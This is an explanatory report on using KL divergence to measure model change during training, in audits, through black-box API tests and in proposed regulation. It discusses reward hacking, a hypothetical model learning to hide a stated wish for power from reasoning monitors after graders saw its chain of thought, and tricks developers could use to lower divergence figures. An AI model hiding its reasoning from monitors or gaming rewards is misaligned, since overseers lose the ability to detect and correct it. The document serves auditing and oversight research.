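| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over actions | Chi-squared over visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
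| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as over actions |

For insulin control, penalties on actions prevented disaster but didn't improve on the reference, while the penalty on visited states achieved most of the possible improvement. The chatbot writes a single reply, so penalizing actions is the same as penalizing visited states. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

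The state-based approach should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. An average KL divergence per action could hide the drift. The total KL divergence of complete transcripts would also reveal much of it, since that total is at least as large as the divergence over the states in the transcripts.

Measuring divergence over visited states is harder because the model doesn't output their probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and use its output to estimate the likelihood ratios, so the penalty is only as accurate as that network. The choice of divergence also matters. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL over visited states has the same weakness to heavy-tailed errors as KL over actions.

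In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues weak in the worst case. Their method trains the policy against the least favorable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In five environments, it achieved higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method. But the correlation depends only on states that the reference policy visits, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that reaches other states.

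## Using divergence in a model audit

The penalties in the previous section apply during training, but an auditor usually examines a model afterward. Suppose evaluators tested a model thoroughly in the spring, and the developer has since released what it calls a minor update. To decide whether the spring results still hold, the auditor needs to find out whether the model has changed, how much, and on which kinds of prompt.

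### What to ask the developer for

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The deployed model, with its numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings | Measuring the model that people actually use |
| The reference model's weights | Calculating any divergence at all |
| Checkpoints saved during training | Finding out when a change appeared |
| The probability that each model gives each token | Calculating likelihood ratios |
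| The reward model or checker, and a record of everything it could read | Finding out what training rewarded |
| A sample of real prompts | Weighting the results by actual use |

A model's numerical precision is easy to overlook. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that developers may evaluate a model at full precision and then release a compressed version, so the evaluation describes a model that users never use. A developer who won't hand over weights can run the auditor's code on its own machines, but the auditor then has to trust that the developer loaded the right files.

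### The procedure

1. Measure the noise. Run the reference on both sets of hardware and software involved, and estimate the divergence between the two runs.
2. Sort the prompts by domain before looking at any results. Include rare domains where a bad answer would do serious harm.
3. In each domain, estimate the average divergence per reply, with its standard error, from replies that the audited model writes.
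4. Read the replies with the largest likelihood ratios. Then have the reference write replies, and read the ones that the audited model makes much less likely.
5. Score replies from both models with the proxy reward and with an independent measure of quality.
6. If checkpoints are available, repeat the measurements on them to see when the change began.

The noise measurement needs care because the divergence is tiny. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares two ways of running the same model, one of which reuses earlier calculations to generate text faster. PyTorch's standard function miscalculated the divergence by more than 600% in two common number formats. Calculating it from the model's raw scores kept the error below 0.05%.

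Auditors can catch behavior that has disappeared by also reading the reference model's replies. If a model used to refuse 10% of requests and now refuses none, the change requires a divergence of only 0.11 nats, and auditors can't see what is missing from the new model's replies alone.

The reward scores help to explain a large divergence:

| Proxy reward | True reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
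| Higher | Higher | Training did what the developer wanted, perhaps with side effects |
| Higher | Same or lower | Overoptimization |
| Same | Lower | Damage from something else, such as compression or unrelated training |
| Same | Same | A change of style, or a change that neither score measures |

These are only starting points, since a model can improve in one domain and deteriorate in another.

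### An average that hides a domain

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's prompts are about medication. The new release diverges from the old one by 12 nats on those and by 0.1 nats on everything else. The average is

$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 12 = 0.34 \text{ nats.}$$

The new release diverges from the old one by an average of 0.34 nats per prompt, but a few prompts about medication supply 71% of the total. On those prompts, a typical reply is about 160,000 times as likely under the new release as under the old one. The average would be the same if the new release diverged by 0.34 nats on every prompt.

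An auditor who draws 200 prompts at random will get about four on medication, and the average will have a standard error of about 0.12 nats. Drawing 100 prompts from each domain keeps the total at 200 and gives a separate figure for each domain. The auditor can still calculate the overall average by weighting the two figures 98 to 2.

This only works for domains that the auditor thought of. To look for others, the auditor can sort all the prompts by their individual divergence and check what the highest ones have in common.

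### How many samples a rare behavior needs

If a model does something once in 1,000 replies, the chance of missing it in *n* replies is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. Getting that chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 replies. An auditor who finds nothing in 3,000 replies can therefore say with 95% confidence that the behavior occurs less than about once in 1,000 replies. If the behavior occurs once in 1,000 medication replies and nowhere else, 3,000 medication prompts are enough, but random sampling would take about 150,000 prompts.

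Measuring a change in the rate of a rare behavior takes more replies than observing the behavior once. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the auditor needs about 12,000 replies from each model before the difference equals two standard errors.

With access to token probabilities, the auditor can avoid some of this sampling by writing harmful replies in advance and scoring them under both models. If a dangerous set of instructions has become a million times as likely, the scores will show it even if the text is still too rare to appear in samples from either model. But a model can express the same harmful content in many wordings, and the prepared replies may not include the ones that became more likely.

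### What an outsider can test

Users, journalists and researchers often have only query access, meaning they can send prompts to a service and read the replies. Several published tests check whether a service still runs the same model. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change at a fixed false-alarm rate.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects replies to the same prompts from two sources and counts how often pairs of replies have the same token in the same position. (A different Gao produced the overoptimization curves.) If pairs from the same source match more often than pairs from different sources, the sources probably run different models. Shuffling the replies between the sources shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

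*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that ranks each reply from an API among 100 replies from a trusted local copy of the model, according to how unusual their tokens are. If the API runs the same model, its replies' ranks are spread evenly from top to bottom. The test needs a local copy, so it only works for models with public weights.

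A single token can be enough to detect a change in a model when the service also returns log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens over time. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

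*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't need them. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its likeliest token, but on some prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and hardware noise make the output alternate between them. Even a tiny change to the parameters usually breaks the tie, and the service then gives the same token every time.

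| Test | Sample from the service | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens | About 250 replies to 25 prompts | 77% median power against compressed and watermarked models |
| Ranking against a local copy | 100 replies to 100 prompts | 39–64% power against 4-bit models, 5–13% against 8-bit models |
| Log probabilities | 10 single tokens | 0.92 |
| Near-tied prompts | 15 single tokens, from 5 prompts | 0.90 |

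The last two figures are the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The ranking test's power is an average over every share of queries, from none to all, that a dishonest provider might divert to the other model. The rows therefore aren't directly comparable.

Results also depend on the setup. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the token-matching test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Different serving software could also make the same model look different. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's replies lacked a leading space, which alone set off the token-matching test every time. An outsider should first try a test on two services known to run the same model, and on a model with a known change.

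The result of an audit also depends on the choice of prompts. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the ranking test had an average power of 39% on ordinary conversations, 30% on math and 14% on code. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services running Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B passed on encyclopedia text and code but failed on general instructions.

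Changes over time also seem common. The log-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in a little over four months, 34 of them affecting models with public weights. The near-tie method found 8 changes among 53 services in 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected users of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

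The most sensitive methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but they can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alarm is a reason to investigate further. Providers can also obstruct these methods. Two services hid the model's reasoning, including its first token, and OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for some models on OpenRouter. If a provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual tokens against a trusted model using the same random seed. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with tests of whole distributions.

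None of these tests gives an answer in bits, but an outsider can calculate a lower bound on the divergence from how often the service refuses requests. A rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 10%, for example, implies a divergence of at least 0.12 bits. An outsider can get a closer estimate when the service returns log probabilities and is advertised as running a model with public weights. The outsider scores the service's replies on a local copy of the model and averages the log ratios, as an auditor with full access would.

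### Harmless and harmful effects of quantization

Kishino and colleagues found that quantization, the rounding of a model's parameters to save memory, can produce as much divergence as fine-tuning. An auditor who measures a large divergence in a quantized model therefore has to work out how much of it comes from rounding.

Benchmark accuracy can miss changes in a model's answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that most compressed models stayed within 1% of the original model's accuracy even though many individual answers changed, because new errors roughly balanced new correct answers.

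Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often a given divergence changes a model's most likely next token, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. For any one model and set of texts, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold across models and texts. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, between 1.3% and 5.7% of these top choices would change.

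The multiplier varies because KL is an average over tokens. If each of 100 tokens diverges by 0.0025 nats, about ten times as many decisions should change as when a single token diverges by 0.25 nats, although the average is the same. Total variation, averaged over tokens, predicted the share of changed decisions much better. For 95% of the copies, that share was between 0.89 and 1.29 times the total variation. Auditors who have both models' token probabilities can report total variation alongside KL with little extra work.

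Even the share of changed decisions doesn't reveal whether the changes are harmful. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked compressed models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and measured how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the same model at full precision:

| Model and label | Measured bits per parameter | Change in rebuttals, all answers | Change among answers that continued the article |
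|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "4-bit" | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Gemma, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen, "1.75-bit" | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 |

Compression down to 4 bits did little harm on this test. Below 3 bits, Qwen often just repeated the opening it was given, while Gemma kept writing but rebutted the stereotype far less. Gemma also endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points according to one AI judge and 5 according to another. Its scores on refusal tests changed by only 3 to 6 points, so those tests alone would have barely revealed the problem.

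Gemma's rebuttals fell from 63.4% of answers to 35.8%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.16 nats per answer. The models that Felicio rounded to 4 bits had a median divergence of 0.108 nats per token, with the original model first in the formula, or about 32 nats over a 300-token answer. Divergence from rounding could easily hide a harmful change.

The best remedy is to compress the reference model in the same way as the audited model and measure the divergence from that compressed copy. If that isn't possible, the direction of the change in probabilities may help show whether rounding caused it. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding shifted the probabilities of a fixed set of texts in nearly the same direction for models of the same type, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. If the audited model's shift is in a different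 direction, rounding probably doesn't fully explain it.

### From how much to toward what

Divergence measures how much training changed a model but not the direction of the change, so ten nats of training toward flattery and ten nats toward accuracy give the same total. In a 2024 experiment, Bostock identified the training objectives of small models from optimization scores, which suggests that an auditor might be able to recover the direction too.

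For a language model, the least-divergence measure offers one way to calculate such scores. The auditor lists possible objectives, measures how often each model satisfies them, and calculates the least divergence that would produce each change. Suppose the total divergence is 0.60 bits per reply:

| Possible objective | Reference | Audited model | Least divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
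| Writing a long reply | 50% | 65% | 0.07 bits |
| Getting the facts right | 60% | 62% | 0.001 bits |

Agreement alone could account for 88% of the divergence, so it is the best candidate. The replies may have become longer only because agreeable replies tend to be long. The auditor can check this by comparing replies of similar length. The method can't find an objective that nobody listed or separate two objectives that favor the same replies on every prompt tested.

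An auditor can use the likelihood ratios to help decide what to put on the list. If training with a KL penalty reached its optimum, ranking replies to one prompt by their likelihood ratios would also rank them by reward, even if the developer kept the reward secret. Real training only approximates this, but the replies ranked highest are still good candidates.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

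Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehavior. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model might learn to leave those signs out. An auditor may therefore want to know whether training put any pressure on the reasoning itself.

Two leading companies have accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered that some of its AI graders could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed reasoning in 8% of the episodes for three Claude models.

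OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small. Letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their scores. The models' scores also stayed fairly constant on a measure of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, which *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) introduced. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised.

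The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. The reviewer imagined a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score only in those. That would be 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it, and the overall monitoring score would hardly change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this kind.

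KL divergence wouldn't reveal it either. Completely removing a statement that used to appear in one of every 1,000 pieces of reasoning requires a divergence of only 0.001 nats. The auditor would have to sample at least 3,000 pieces of reasoning from a checkpoint saved before the affected training, find the statement there, and notice that it was missing from the later model.

Graders can also influence reasoning that isn't included in their inputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that rewarding good-looking answers may change the reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both. The Redwood reviewer thinks this could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that later models could inherit obscured reasoning if developers train them on examples from earlier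 ones. An auditor should ask what the graders were given and where the training data came from, because this information can establish that there was pressure even when the outputs can't.

### Findings that divergence can support alone

If the estimated divergence is several standard errors above the noise, the auditor can report that the model's outputs have changed on the prompts tested. The auditor can also compare domains to see where the outputs changed most, provided the comparison accounts for differences in reply length.

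A small enough divergence supports the stronger finding that no behavior became much more or less frequent on the tested prompts. If the divergence is *D* nats per reply, the frequency of any behavior can have changed by at most √(*D*/2). That limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and one point at 0.0002 nats. The auditor should use the upper end of the confidence interval for *D*. Few real updates will meet the one-point limit, and rounding alone will often produce a divergence too large to meet it.

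An auditor needs other evidence to claim that the change was harmful, that it improved the model, or that training aimed at a particular goal. In the medication example, a defensible report might state that replies on medication diverged by 12 nats from the spring release, while two runs of the spring release differed by 0.01 nats. It would recommend repeating the medication tests before anyone relied on the spring results. The people who read the new answers would judge whether they are dangerous.

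## Setting regulatory thresholds

Regulators can't audit every model in this much detail, so legislators need a simple test for which models carry extra duties. Current laws use the amount of computation used in training. This measures effort, but a little training can change a model's behavior a lot. Divergence measures the change in outputs directly, so it might seem a better trigger for these duties, particularly when someone modifies an existing model.

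### The compute thresholds in force

The laws count floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. The EU's AI Act, as amended up to July 27, 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

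Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it doesn't. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

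In practice, whether a modification meets the one-third rule depends mostly on the amount of data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 110 billion parameters reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 15 trillion tokens. Further training of the same model would need about 5 trillion more tokens to reach one third of that compute. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would use 1/500,000 as many tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

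The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the provider itself trains the model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The provider must keep assessing the model's risks, but no threshold determines when an update is large enough to require a full set of new tests.

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026, and the state must review its definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027 (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold but adds the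 condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. Unlike California's, it also explicitly covers distilled models, which are trained to imitate a covered model.

### Whether compute is still a useful proxy

In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, the research group Epoch AI argues that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and increasing it reliably produced a more capable model. Later stages now matter much more. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably its starting point. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

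DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case, because its base model is known. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as pretraining, while the GPU hours DeepSeek reported for R1 suggest about 5%. On either estimate, an outside company doing the same training would have stayed under the EU's one-third criterion.

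Distillation can also produce a capable model with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The EU's total excludes reward models and the compute used to train the teacher. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. Read literally, this exception would let a developer lower its total by publishing the data. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, so a provider could report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in good faith for a model slightly over the threshold.

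Some critics object that the number is out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the number without a new law, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, but the July text still has 10<sup>25</sup>. Raising it would exempt some harmless models but make it easier to miss small, dangerous ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just below a threshold, leaving their models more prone to error than they need to be.

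The case for keeping compute thresholds is mainly practical. Developers allocate compute before they train, auditors can check it afterward, and the figures are comparable between companies. The EU can therefore require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Epoch AI points out that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most compute. Mistakes can also be corrected, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

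This defense is convincing for large new models but much weaker for modifications, which can make a model dangerous with almost no compute.

### What a divergence threshold would catch

A law could require new safety tests whenever a modified model's KL divergence from the original exceeds some limit. *Clause AI-6*, a self-published specification, proposes a similar rule that would require a deployed model's outputs to stay within a certified KL limit of a sealed baseline. Such a rule could in principle catch the fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens, however little compute it used.

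The difficulty is choosing the limit. Some harmful changes require little divergence, and some harmless ones produce a lot:

| Change | Divergence per reply |
|---|---|
| Refusals of dangerous requests fall from 95% to 5%, measured on those requests | At least 2.6 nats |
| The same change, measured on prompts of which one in 1,000 is dangerous | At least 0.003 nats |
| Every reply opens with a phrase that the original used one time in a million | 13.8 nats |
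| Rounding the parameters to 4 bits, with 300-token replies | About 32 nats |

The first two rows are lower bounds calculated from the refusal rates. The last row uses Felicio's measured median, with the original model first in the formula. A limit of 10 nats would require new tests for the catchphrase and the compression, and might still miss the loss of refusals. A lower limit, applied separately to dangerous requests, would work better, but it would also apply to many routine updates.

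Divergence does poorly on the criteria for a regulatory threshold that compute meets. A developer can't know the divergence before training. A controller that adjusts the KL penalty can keep divergence near a target during one stage of reinforcement learning, but only on the training prompts and only relative to that stage's reference model.

Measuring the divergence takes little computing time for someone who has both models. But a company that fine-tunes a closed model through its provider's service usually has neither the weights nor the full token probabilities, so it would depend on the provider for the measurement. The EU's compute rule provides a substitute figure for modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute, but there is no obvious equivalent for divergence.

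The figure would also be easy to dispute unless the law specified the reference, the prompts, the sampling settings and the averaging method. Even then, equal figures wouldn't mean equal optimization if the developers had used different methods.

A model trained from scratch may have no sensible reference, since neither random text nor the developer's previous model works well as one. Pretraining loss is a more natural measure for such a model, and the DoNews article on OpenAI's perplexity data reports that the company called for safety limits based on it. But pretraining loss would not capture the improvement in R1-Zero, which came from reinforcement learning.

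### Official proposals to define a new model by its behavior

The AI Act already defines a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This definition doesn't carry over easily to general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the closest thing to an official proposal for general-purpose models. It belongs to a collection that informed the guidelines (European Commission, 2025), but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The study suggests two ways to measure a change in behavior directly, neither of which is KL divergence.

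One way to measure the difference between two models is to score their capabilities in four cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences. If each capability keeps moving in the same direction across successive updates, the differences between versions add up exactly to the difference between the first version and the last. This property, which KL divergence lacks, is useful to a regulator tracking many small updates.

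The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions using a score called CAPA:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach if they gave the correct options the same average probabilities as these two. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always give their chosen option a probability of 100%. If they make the same mistakes, the score is 1. If they make mistakes on entirely different questions, they agree 60% of the time, slightly less than the expected 65%, and the score is −0.15. Their capability scores could be the same in both cases.

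CAPA is hard to use as a legal test because an unchanged model can get a low score. If a model gives the correct option 70% on every question and each of the other three 10%, its observed and expected agreement with its own copy are both 52%, so the score is zero. Real models vary more between questions, but a regulator would still need to compare two scores, the modified model's against the original and the original's against its own copy. KL divergence doesn't need this baseline because it is always zero between identical models.

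Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability scores because breadth defines a general-purpose model. But a model that stops refusing dangerous requests may have the same capabilities as before. They acknowledge that a model's propensities can change in this way and leave measuring them to future work. They also decline to set a threshold, which they consider a policy choice that needs more data. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, so for now behavioral tests have to come after training.

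### Ways to lower the figure without reducing the optimization

A legal limit on divergence would give developers a reason to make the number smaller, and several methods would leave the final model just as optimized:

| What the developer does | Figure before | Figure after |
|---|---|---|
| Adds chatbot data to pretraining, so that the base model already answers 90% of questions instead of 50% | 0.92 bits | 0.10 bits |
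| Measures a 90/10 coin against a fair coin at a temperature of 2 instead of 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Adds 700 tokens of predictable boilerplate to 300-token replies that diverge by 12 nats | 0.040 nats per token | 0.012 nats per token |
| Adds unaffected prompts, so that the share of affected ones falls from 50% to 5% | 6 nats | 0.6 nats |
| Releases a change in ten equal steps and measures each from the previous release | 100 nats | 1 nat per release |

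In the first row, the final model answers 99% of questions, as in the earlier example. The fourth row assumes 12 nats on each affected prompt. The last row assumes that divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

Developers could also build the new behavior into the reference. If the reference already behaves exactly like the new model in 1% of conversations, no reply can become more than 100 times as likely, so the divergence can't exceed about 6.6 bits. They could do this whenever they chose the reference after deciding what the new model should do.

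A developer can also leave the parameters alone and rewrite the system prompt, connect the model to new tools or keep the best of 16 replies. The model's own divergence then stays at zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count such techniques as modifications of the model. A rule could instead cover the whole deployed system, but best-of-*n* sampling would still usually produce a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning for the same improvement.

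A regulator could prevent some of this by using the last fully tested release as the reference, keeping a sealed copy, and requiring developers to report the total divergence per reply in each domain. The choice of prompts is harder to protect. If the test prompts are public, a developer can apply a strong KL penalty on those prompts and a weak one everywhere else. If they are secret, developers can't calculate their own figures to check whether they comply. A change that appears only after a rare trigger would probably escape both kinds of test.

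Developers can game compute thresholds too, for example through distillation. But getting under a compute threshold usually means training less or finding a more efficient method, whereas many ways to lower a divergence figure take almost no effort.

### Legal trigger, reporting item or prompt for new tests

Divergence is not yet ready to be a legal trigger. A threshold that determines whether a company has a legal duty needs a measurement procedure that neither the company nor the regulator can easily dispute. No official procedure exists for divergence, and work on standards for general-purpose models has barely begun. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had not requested such standards as of October 2026.

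Requiring developers to report the measurement would be easier than setting a threshold. Providers in the EU already have to keep their technical documentation up to date, and could include the divergence between successive releases, along with the reference, prompts and settings used to measure it. The Commission can request information and access to models, so it could check a figure that looked suspicious. Developers would also have less reason to manipulate a number that didn't decide their legal status. The main risk is that readers would treat the figures as a ranking of companies.

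The most promising regulatory use of a measurement in bits is to prompt new tests, especially when a provider updates its own model. If the new release diverged from the last tested one by more than a set amount in any domain, the provider would repeat the tests for that domain. A false alarm would mean some extra testing but wouldn't change anyone's legal status. A small divergence shouldn't excuse a provider from its regular tests, because developers would then gain from lowering the measured divergence, and narrow changes could go untested.

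The same approach could help when outsiders modify a model using little compute. Under the EU guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changed the model, and the one-third criterion is only an indicator of such a change. A regulator could therefore treat a large divergence on dangerous requests as a reason to test a modified model, even if the modifier had used far less than a third of the original compute. The regulator would then use the test results, rather than the divergence, to decide whether the modifier had become a provider.
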